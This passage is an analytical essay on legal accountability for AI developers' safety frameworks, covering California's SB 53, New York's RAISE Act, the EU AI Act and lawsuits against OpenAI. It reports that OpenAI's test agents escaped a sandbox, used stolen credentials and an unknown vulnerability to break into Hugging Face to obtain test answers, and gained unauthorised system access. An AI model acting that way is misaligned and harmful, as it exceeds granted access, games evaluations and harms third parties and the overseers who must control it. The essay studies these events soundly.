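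The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent. The worst results concerned the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The other five must therefore have averaged about

(16 × 17) ÷ 5 ≈ 54 percent

on security. A zero does not prove that a company left its weights unprotected, because the researchers could count only what it had disclosed, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. But the public can't tell a secret precaution from a missing one.

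A high score also gives only limited assurance of safety. OpenAI ranked first, but less than a year later its agents broke into Hugging Face. The rubric measured whether companies had shown that they were keeping their 2023 promises, which did not cover everything that could go wrong.

### Decisions that cost the developer something

Several costly decisions OpenAI made in the summer and autumn of 2026 test whether its framework is binding in practice.

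On 1 September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cyber capability, the highest level in its framework and one it had never used before. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Version 2 of the framework requires safeguards against Critical capabilities during development as well as before release. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, which presumably lost it some business.

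OpenAI began releasing a restricted version of Astra two days after rating it Critical, having judged for itself that the restrictions were sufficient. A Critical rating also has some benefit for the company, because customers and investors can take it as evidence that the model is extremely capable. Still, OpenAI applied the framework's test and accepted limits that followed from the result, which connects this decision to a written duty more clearly than any other it made that year.

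The training pauses were probably more painful. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company halted one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks in August, and put its largest planned run on hold for longer. In September the company paused much more of its work after an agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access. On 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's greater capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

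Outside pressure could explain much of this. Hugging Face had detected the July attack before OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility, so OpenAI could not have kept it quiet. Another attack would have invited lawsuits and regulation, and California did sue in November. A developer that ignores its own published framework also risks breaking state law. OpenAI had a commercial reason too, since few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

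The researchers' objections suggest that people inside OpenAI also influenced the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, but they do not show that the framework did. Version 2 of the framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, and a model that disregards its instructions does not automatically cross any of them. OpenAI may have held the model back because its staff thought it unsafe, whether or not the framework required this.

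In a similar case, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would postpone the start of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Mathur reports that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so six weeks is a substantial part of a lead. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the pressure on the company to satisfy Wall Street while keeping to its safety values.

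Anthropic may also have other motives. The new computing clusters protect its trade secrets as well as the public, and a company that asks for legislation looks more convincing if it has already slowed down. Amodei has pointed to earlier choices that disadvantaged the company, including strict filters on biological questions and a delay to its Mythos model. Thezvi accepts that they did, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

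The delay came less than three weeks after Anthropic found that it had crossed its research threshold, but Amodei presented it as a voluntary step towards a higher standard. It is therefore evidence that the company will sometimes give up an advantage, but weaker evidence that its policy can make it do so. Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. This rule leaves much less to judgement, and anyone with access to the company's records could check whether it had waited.

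## Which laws make a developer answerable to its own safety framework?

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, turns some of a developer's promises into legal duties. Anthropic, for example, wrote its own 14-day rule and could repeal it at any time. But while the rule stands, breaking it may also break the law, if the rule is part of the framework California requires. New York has adopted a similar law, and the European Union lets a regulator question what a developer promises.

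### Whom California's law covers

The statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a company can't stay under the limit by training in stages. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

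Only large developers need a framework. A start-up that uses investors' money to train an equally dangerous model doesn't need one, though it still has to report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

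The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and the security of unreleased weights. One of the ten is how the developer reviews its safeguards before deploying a model or using one extensively inside the company, so a framework that covered only public release, like the invented clause, would be incomplete.

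But the law does not set a required level of safety under any of these headings. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a "very light-touch approach" that prescribes no particular standards for what developers disclose. Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise describes requirements that companies can fill in as they establish best practices.

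The reason for this was political. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. According to the committee, amendments to its successor removed independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

### Breaking the framework and changing it

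California's attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious incident, makes a prohibited false statement or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The last ground makes the framework legally binding. Before 2026, anyone trying to enforce a framework usually had to find a contract or show that the promise had misled people. Now the attorney general can compare the framework with what the company did. The provision doesn't require proof that the company meant to break its promise, although the size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation was.

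The developer can still change its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification.

A company might use the 30 days it has to publish a change to escape a requirement in its framework. Suppose the framework requires two weeks of outside testing before each release. The company deletes this requirement on 2 March, releases an untested model on 3 March and publishes the change on 1 April. It would argue that it complied with the framework in force on the day of the release. The attorney general could reply that the law requires compliance with a *published* framework, so an unpublished amendment is no excuse. That seems the better reading, but the text doesn't settle it. Anthropic avoids the problem by promising in its policy to publish amendments no later than the day they take effect.

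The duty to justify a change may matter more than the deadline. A justification is a statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, and the law forbids false statements about that. If a company writes that it dropped tests because experience showed they were unnecessary, but its emails show that it dropped them to avoid delaying a launch, the attorney general has a case. The company could have avoided the case only by publicly admitting that it wanted to launch sooner.

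### An honest statement must also be reasonable

No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such a statement about their compliance with their own frameworks. The legislature added a late exception to the ban for any statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

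The word "and" makes the exception much narrower than an ordinary good-faith defence. If a company announces that its model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, and this turns out to be false, the exception applies only if the company honestly believed the claim and had reasonable grounds for it.

| | A reasonable developer could have said it | No reasonable developer would have said it |
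|---|---|---|
| **The company believed it** | The exception applies | No exception |
| **The company did not believe it** | No exception | No exception |

An honesty test alone would also excuse the company in the top right cell, which sincerely believed something its own test results contradicted. A biased safety team could easily make the same mistake, though the biased team described earlier would probably still qualify for the exception because its 9 percent estimate was within the range of the evidence.

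On the text, the exception would not help a developer accused of breaking its framework. It applies to "this subdivision", which deals only with statements, while the penalty for failing to comply with a framework is in a different section that has no such defence.

For example, a company might promise in its framework to run a biological-weapons test before every release. A contractor falsely reports that it ran the test, and the company repeats this in public and releases the model. The company's false statement falls under the exception if it had good reason to trust the contractor. But the company still didn't comply with its framework, because it released the model without the promised test.

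Honesty can still become relevant through the framework's own wording, for instance if the company promises only the tests that it "deems necessary".

California's older Unfair Competition Law has no comparable exception. A statement likely to deceive the public can break that law even if the speaker believed it. SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, so the attorney general can sue under either law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies, but the complaint's caption cites older laws, not SB 53.

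### What the attorney general would have to prove

The invented clause from earlier reads, "We will not deploy a model with High cyber capability unless we judge our safeguards sufficient." If the red team got past the safeguards in two hours and the executives released the model anyway, the attorney general would have to prove five things to win a penalty for breach of the framework.

1. **The developer is large enough.** Its revenue and computing power are matters of record, so this should be easy.
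2. **The clause is part of its framework.** OpenAI keeps its California framework separate from its broader Preparedness Framework, and it could argue that only the former counts. But the statute defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. A court might decide that a policy with another title fits this definition too.
3. **The developer deployed the model.** The statute defines this as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. If the clause uses the word in the same sense, internal testing doesn't count.
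4. **The model had High cyber capability.** The clause doesn't reserve this judgement to the company, so the attorney general can bring outside experts to prove it.
5. **The company did not judge its safeguards sufficient.** As with "deems necessary", this means proving that the executives were dishonest or never formed a view, and the red team's report alone doesn't prove either.

The case would probably fail on the last element. That element would be much easier to prove if the framework also described how the company judges its safeguards. For example, if the framework required a written finding from a safety committee and the committee never met, nobody would have to investigate what the executives believed.

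The attorney general might have a stronger case over what the company said when it released the model. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the time of release. If the summary says "testing showed that our safeguards are robust", the red team's report shows that this is false or at least misleading. The executives' sincerity is not enough to defend the statement, because it must also have been reasonable. A developer can therefore face a stricter test for describing its safeguards than for relying on them.

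A careful lawyer would change the summary to "we judged our safeguards sufficient", which is true if the executives did judge them sufficient. The summary could still be misleading if it left out the red team's success. The company may redact details to protect security or trade secrets, but it has to explain the redaction and keep the full version for five years, so the evidence should still exist if the attorney general asks for it.

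But the attorney general has to know to ask. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, points out that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does protect employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a violation. In this example, the most likely whistleblower would be somebody on the red team.

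### What a violation costs

The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for any company that needs a framework. For one with revenue only just above $500 million, it comes to

$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2 percent

of a year's revenue. For a developer with an invented $20 billion a year, it is

$1 million ÷ $20 billion = 0.005 percent.

Such a company takes in about $2.3 million an hour, so it would earn the maximum penalty back in 26 minutes.

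How much a developer really has to fear therefore depends on how a court counts violations, and SB 53 doesn't define the word. Suppose a framework promises a monthly security test for each of five models, and the company skips all the tests for a year. A court could count

- one decision to stop testing, for a maximum of $1 million;
- five untested models, for $5 million; or
- 5 × 12 = 60 missed tests, for $60 million.

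If each test costs $100,000, the company saved $6 million by skipping them. That is more than it would owe under the first two counts but far less than under the third.

California's Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but the total depends on how courts count violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at only $1,250 per violation but had counted a very large number of separate communications. If violations are counted this way, a misleading safety claim that reached thousands of customers could cost a developer more under this older law than under SB 53.

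A penalty may also worry a developer less than a court order. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the state's suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. SB 53 provides only for penalties when a developer breaks its framework. It mentions injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something, only as a way to protect whistleblowers.

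Private parties might be able to use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce SB 53. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a court can order a business to stop a practice that violates another statute, and private parties can seek such an order if they lost money or property because of the practice. SB 53 lets only the attorney general collect its penalties, but it doesn't expressly rule out a private suit for an injunction. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups seek an injunction against five AI companies. Whether a breach of a safety framework could support such a suit is unsettled.

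### New York moved towards California

New York's legislature first passed a much stricter law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, which compares SB 53 with the RAISE Act, puts the RAISE Act's maximum penalties at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

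The invented clause would have mattered much less under the ban on unreasonable risk. A court could have found the release unreasonably dangerous no matter how honestly the executives had judged their safeguards or what they had promised in their framework.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban and follows California's model, in which large developers publish a framework and must comply with it. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's law still differs from California's in two useful ways. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no imminent danger. The Act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator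 to oversee developers, read their frameworks and make rules.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that reflected existing industry practice became law. Congress could still replace all of these laws. SB 53, for example, does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

### In Europe the developer sets the criteria but lacks the last word

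The EU's AI Act starts from duties set in the law itself. Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate that risk, test the model, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold.

A Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. A provider that doesn't sign must show the European Commission that it has another adequate way to comply.

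Each signatory writes a safety and security framework that sets its own criteria for deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable. It must justify these criteria, define measurable tiers of risk, and allow a margin for error. It then applies the criteria to its own model and goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Up to this point, the developer decides nearly as much for itself as it does in California.

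The difference is that the Commission's AI Office can disagree. The Office can demand documents and evaluate the model itself. The Commission can require stronger safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with $20 billion in revenue, the limit would be

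0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million,

as much as the maximum for 600 violations in California.

If the executives in the red-team example had honestly judged their safeguards sufficient, they would have kept their promise under California law. In the EU, the Office could still conclude that the company had failed to mitigate the risk and have the Commission require it to do more. If the company had been careful, it should avoid a fine but would still have to fix the model. American car law similarly separates recalls from penalties.

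| | California | New York, from 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit on acceptable risk? | Developer | Developer | Developer, subject to the Commission's review |
| Is it unlawful to break one's own framework? | Yes | Yes | Not in itself, but it is evidence of a breach of the Act |
| Can an authority object that a complete framework is too weak? | No | Not under the Act itself | Yes, if it fails to mitigate systemic risk |
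| Maximum fine, as a share of $20 billion in revenue | 0.005% per violation | 0.005%, then 0.015% | 3% |

The European rule is stronger as written, but the Office has to show that a developer did too little when there is no agreed standard for how much is enough. Neither the Act nor the Code contains a figure like the 10 percent limit in the Carnegie Endowment's primer. It would be hard to call a company negligent if it followed its own published criteria and explained them well.

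### Declaring one's own system low-risk

The AI Act also contains a much clearer example of self-assessment, though it concerns products such as hiring software rather than catastrophic risks from frontier models. The Act lists uses of AI that it treats as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring and education. Under Article 6(3), the provider of a system with a listed use can decide that the system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

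The provider can't exempt a system from high-risk classification on its opinion alone. The system must do something limited, such as performing a narrow procedural task, preparing for a human assessment or improving work that a person has already finished. Software that only converts job applications into a standard format would probably qualify. Software that profiles people never qualifies, so a tool that ranks applicants by predicted performance stays high-risk.

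A provider that uses the exception must write down its assessment before it sells the system, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to national authorities on request. The authorities can reclassify the system if they disagree. The provider faces a fine for the misclassification itself only if it chose the wrong category to avoid the rules. If it made an honest mistake, it only has to correct it, as with frontier models.

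The amendments that took effect in July 2026 kept this arrangement but postponed the high-risk duties for listed uses until 2 December 2027. The Commission had also proposed abolishing the registration requirement for self-exempted systems, but Parliament and the member states kept it. Without the register, authorities would have had no list of the companies that had exempted themselves, and so little idea whose assessments to request.

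### Do these laws reward vague promises?

In California, a developer that promises in its safety framework to give outside testers four weeks with every new model breaks the law if it releases one without any outside testing. A developer that promises only to "consider external testing where appropriate" almost certainly doesn't break the law by doing the same, though the public is equally exposed to both models. This gives developers a reason to make vaguer commitments in their next frameworks.

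Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that SB 53 would allow a company to declare that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A company that regrets a promise can drop it by publishing an update. A developer that discovers a catastrophic risk in a model already on the market has no duty under the law to reduce it unless its own framework imposes one.

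California's law requires a framework to consist of "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks. A page saying that the company had no protocols would hardly fit that definition, and the attorney general could treat it as a failure to publish a compliant document. But a company could cover all ten required subjects in general terms while committing to very little. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, says California still has to decide how much detail to expect.

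Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* makes the stronger claim that the law's standard for catastrophic risk creates a duty of care which regulators and courts can evaluate. The law's text doesn't support this very well. The definition of "catastrophic risk" determines what the framework and reports must cover, but no provision forbids a developer from creating such a risk. The legislature did write that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but only in its findings, which impose no duty.

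Publicity may also put some pressure on developers to avoid vague frameworks, because customers, employees and rivals can read what they publish and researchers can compare it. But publicity alone had not made their promises demanding by 2025. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve published frameworks that year, the best reached only 35 percent, although many of the companies had been publishing for a year or more.

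A minimum standard deals with the problem more directly. If every large developer had to give outside testers four weeks, a vague promise would no longer be an advantage. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests that federal agencies could draw such standards from the best practices companies have already adopted. A company that already pays for thorough testing could then have a reason to publish the details rather than stay vague, because a regulator might impose the same cost on its competitors.

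The frameworks revised since January 2026 offer only mixed evidence that SB 53 has made companies promise less. Anthropic dropped its main promise less than two months after the law took effect. The timing is consistent with such an effect, but the company blamed competition, and a company concerned only with its legal exposure would have been unlikely to add new duties such as the Risk Reports. OpenAI had already loosened its promises by adding its competitor clause in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed the bill.

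The separate legal documents that Anthropic and OpenAI keep are better evidence, because they seem to limit what the state can enforce. This separation may be worth tolerating if a company would otherwise never write down its more ambitious practices. It also protects the company less than it appears to, because a published voluntary policy is still a statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. If the company claims to follow the policy and doesn't, the attorney general can sue over the claim, whichever document the promise is in.

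## What has happened when someone tried to hold an AI developer to its own words?

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that chief executive Sam Altman said was the company's first to reach its High level for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the argument that followed over what else that rating required.

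### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists several requirements for a model with High cyber capability. One is safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. These safeguards should keep the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and OpenAI is supposed to have them in place before using the model on a large scale internally. The entry for High cyber capability doesn't mention any further condition.

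The Midas Project read the requirement literally. On that reading, the model needed the safeguards because it was rated High, and OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it also called the wording "ambiguous". In the safety report it published with the model, OpenAI had tried to clarify that the extra safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, so it saw no breach.

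The case largely depends on which reading is adopted. If High capability is enough to trigger the duty, an outsider only has to show that the safeguards were missing. If the duty also depends on long-range autonomy, the outsider has to show that the model had it, and OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The company relied instead on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a decent reason to doubt OpenAI's finding, but it doesn't prove the finding wrong.

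Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and didn't think they were ambiguous. The Midas Project said that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

The timing is the most troubling part of OpenAI's defence. The company published its interpretation together with the model, when it already knew which reading the model would satisfy. If it had added the words "and long-range autonomy" to the framework a few months earlier, critics could have judged the change on its merits. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks, but a developer that calls a change a clarification can argue that it has changed nothing.

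California's attorney general could have tested this argument. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public action over the model appears to have followed. OpenAI says it is confident it complied with SB 53, and no authority has publicly said which reading is correct.

### Who should interpret an ambiguous promise?

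When other rules can't resolve an uncertainty in a contract, California's Civil Code requires courts to interpret it against the party who caused it. This contract-law rule is known as *contra proferentem*, "against the one who puts it forward". An insurer that writes an unclear exclusion into a policy therefore usually has to pay the claim. By the same rule, if both readings of OpenAI's framework are reasonable, the safeguards were due as soon as the model was rated High.

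The rule doesn't apply directly, because a safety framework is not a contract. OpenAI could also cite the competing tradition of reading laws that impose penalties narrowly, so that nobody is punished without fair warning. But that argument is weak because OpenAI chose the words itself and could easily have clarified them at any time.

American courts have dealt with a similar problem in government agencies, which often interpret regulations they wrote. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the US Supreme Court limited when judges should defer to an agency's reading. The regulation must still be ambiguous after the court has tried all the usual tools of interpretation. The agency's reading must also be reasonable, draw on its expertise and reflect its considered judgement, not a convenient position adopted to defend something it had already done.

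OpenAI's reading would pass part of this test. It makes technical sense, since a model that can hack but can't work alone for long has less opportunity to cause trouble unsupervised. OpenAI would find it harder to show that it hadn't adopted the reading for convenience. It also seems to deserve less deference than an agency, because it was interpreting a rule that bound itself, while agencies mostly interpret rules that bind other people.

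A serious objection to interpreting every ambiguity against the developer is that the rule could penalize detail, since a company that publishes forty detailed pages creates more ambiguities than one that publishes four general ones. The rule also doesn't help with vagueness. A court can choose between two meanings of "High", but "appropriate safeguards" has only one meaning, which allows almost anything.

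A narrower rule would avoid some of these problems. A court could accept a developer's reasonable interpretation if the developer had published it before knowing the model's test results, and otherwise interpret ambiguous wording against the developer. Developers could still correct honest drafting mistakes, but only before they knew which correction would help them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

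Five months after this dispute, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several AI agents in a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to be isolated. KQED explains that OpenAI had told the agents to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or break into another company's servers. The agents left the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said they had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get in.

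Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and about 700 of them joined the attack to steal the answers to the test. METR, which examined the agents' behaviour, thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing.

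SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, said the attack "did not meet the threshold". The statute's definition explains why. It covers:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, if someone is killed or injured as a result;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
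- loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone; and
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The attack injured nobody and, as far as is known, caused far less than the $1 billion in damage that would make it a catastrophe under the law. Only the item on deception might have applied, since hundreds of agents had evaded OpenAI's controls. But escaping from a sandbox is not necessarily deception, and somebody would also have to judge how much the escape had raised the risk of a catastrophe.

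Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks Governor Newsom was wrong to choose it over the stricter SB 1047. Under that bill, a model acting on its own without a user's request would have counted as a safety incident if its behavior demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. This wording doesn't require an injury, so OpenAI would have had more trouble arguing that it had nothing to report.

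The title of Pho's article slightly overstates Snow's answer, though, which was about the duty to report. An event that nobody has to report can still involve a breach of the developer's framework or show that its public statements were false, and Snow's answer settles neither question.

OpenAI now wants the law to cover such events. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require monitoring of models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information.

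### What California accuses OpenAI of

In its complaint of 16 November 2026, the state alleges that OpenAI's conduct did not match what it had told the public. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI had assured people that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. The complaint alleges that the company instead removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in a flawed environment, and "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out.

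The phrase "ignored or missed" makes the case easier to prove because the state doesn't have to find out which happened. The statements would be misleading either way. If OpenAI's staff ignored the signs, they knew that the testing was not under control, and if they missed them, the monitoring was worse than the company had said.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. A company doesn't normally break the law by departing from an unpublished policy, because the policy isn't a promise to the public. But if OpenAI told customers that it followed strict procedures and its records show that it didn't, the policy becomes evidence that the statement was false.

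Other allegations concern events before and after July. IBTimes UK mentions access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June. The complaint also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems, and that the company admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure comes from OpenAI's own report to the state and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

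The complaint's caption and opening allegations do not rely on SB 53, and press accounts describe only two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. The case could still involve SB 53 indirectly, because a violation of another statute can support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law.

The changes in testing that the state wants a court to order may matter more to OpenAI than the fines. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named companies, the maximum would be

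80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

Counting misleading communications one by one, as the judge did in the Johnson & Johnson case, could produce a far larger sum.

Bonta could also use the binding agreement he and OpenAI signed in 2025, when he cleared its restructuring into a for-profit company. The agreement includes security commitments, among them an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) takes this from a Politico report. A party to an agreement can usually enforce it without proving that anyone was misled, but neither of the two claims in the suit is for breach of this agreement.

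OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions. But the state says OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can publish a lot and still withhold what an investigator asks for. The state's allegations remain untested.

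### When is a safety promise deceptive?

OpenAI might argue that it was taking part in a public debate about AI safety, and that free speech protects even mistaken contributions. Nike tried this defence in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Marc Kasky had sued the company over press releases and letters defending working conditions at its suppliers' factories. The California Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that a company's factual statements about its own operations can count as commercial speech if the company makes them to win or keep customers. Free speech protections do not cover false commercial speech. The parties settled, so no court decided whether Nike's statements were false.

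A company has a better defence if its statement was vague. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had misled its shareholders with an ethics code that its chief executive then broke. The court regarded the code as a set of aspirations, not a factual claim that everybody followed it. The case concerned securities law, but judges in consumer cases draw a similar line between facts and general praise. They would probably treat "We care deeply about safety" as general praise, but "We monitor every test around the clock" as a factual claim, because the company's records can show whether it is true.

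The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI on 1 June, challenges advertising that presented ChatGPT as safe for teenagers and as a reliable source of expert help. Its first paragraph reads only "Not so", with a footnote to OpenAI's page on parental controls. The complaint also quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", which would be very hard to prove false. An advertisement that says a product has a particular protection for children is easier to test.

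Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is suing OpenAI under the state's deceptive-practices law and for negligence, product liability, fraud and public nuisance. The suit brings ten claims against five OpenAI companies and Altman personally, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). In September a federal judge sent the case back to Florida's courts, ruling that the federal court lacked jurisdiction over these state-law claims, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

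The Federal Trade Commission can bring deception claims nationwide. An official there confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, though this doesn't mean it has found any violation. Under the Commission's long-standing policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, and the Commission doesn't have to prove intent. An industry-wide inquiry also avoids OpenAI's objection that the California suit singles out one company. But as the Safe Harbor cases showed, the Commission can be slow to act, and a first deception of this kind usually brings no fine.

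### Asking a court to tie OpenAI to the mast

On 28 September Uthmeier asked the Florida court for a temporary order against OpenAI. Most of his requests concern ChatGPT's users, such as barring OpenAI from offering it to minors, but one would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent third-party safeguards and approval. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, he argues that he only needs to show a substantial likelihood of winning, not that Florida would suffer irreparable harm without the order.

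Uthmeier's motion uses Altman's own statements. Five days earlier, Altman had agreed before the UN Security Council that companies should not train a model unless they can make an extremely strong case that it will stay under human control. Uthmeier wrote that the defendants had "publicly endorsed" the order he wanted and had "asked the government to tie them to the mast", as Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* reports.

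The image comes from Homer's *Odyssey*, where Odysseus has his crew tie him up so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. It suits the problem of self-assessed duties because Odysseus doesn't trust his own later judgement and gives somebody else control of the ropes. It is weaker as a legal argument. Altman had called for rules that would bind every developer, which doesn't mean he agreed that OpenAI should be bound alone. His statement also describes what companies should do, but it doesn't promise customers in Florida anything or show that OpenAI's advertising misled them.

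OpenAI answered that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would work with Florida and other states on policies for the whole industry, according to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. The judge had not ruled on the request by the end of September.

Florida and California have both based part of their cases on OpenAI's own disclosures. Developers could respond by disclosing less, and a lawyer who read the two complaints might well advise a client not to count how often it loses control of its AI systems. Courts can hardly ignore such admissions, though. A better answer would be a legal duty to keep these records and hand them over, because developers could no longer protect themselves by staying silent.

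### A private suit in Hawaii

Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar who lives in Hawaii, had earlier tried to hold OpenAI to its own proposals without a government's help. In 2025 he filed a federal suit asking for a temporary ban on ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products in the state until the company adopted safety measures it had itself called for. The measures listed in his Scientific American article, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, include restoring OpenAI's commitment to spend 20 percent of its computing resources on safety research and following the ideas in its essay on planning for artificial general intelligence.

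Hunt's four claims were for defective products, failure to warn, negligent design and public nuisance, not for breach of a promise. He used OpenAI's proposals to show what a careful company would do. American courts often admit a company's own rules as evidence of reasonable care, but they don't usually treat them as the legal standard. If they did, a factory that required two safety checks where one was enough would be negligent whenever it skipped the extra one, and it would be at less legal risk without the rule.

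A private plaintiff in a federal court also has to show a concrete injury of his own, and a danger everybody shares is a poor basis for that. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case on another ground, arguing that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president. No court is known to have granted the pause Hunt wanted. State attorneys general are in a better position because state law authorises them to sue on behalf of the public.

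### Which claim is hardest to defend against?

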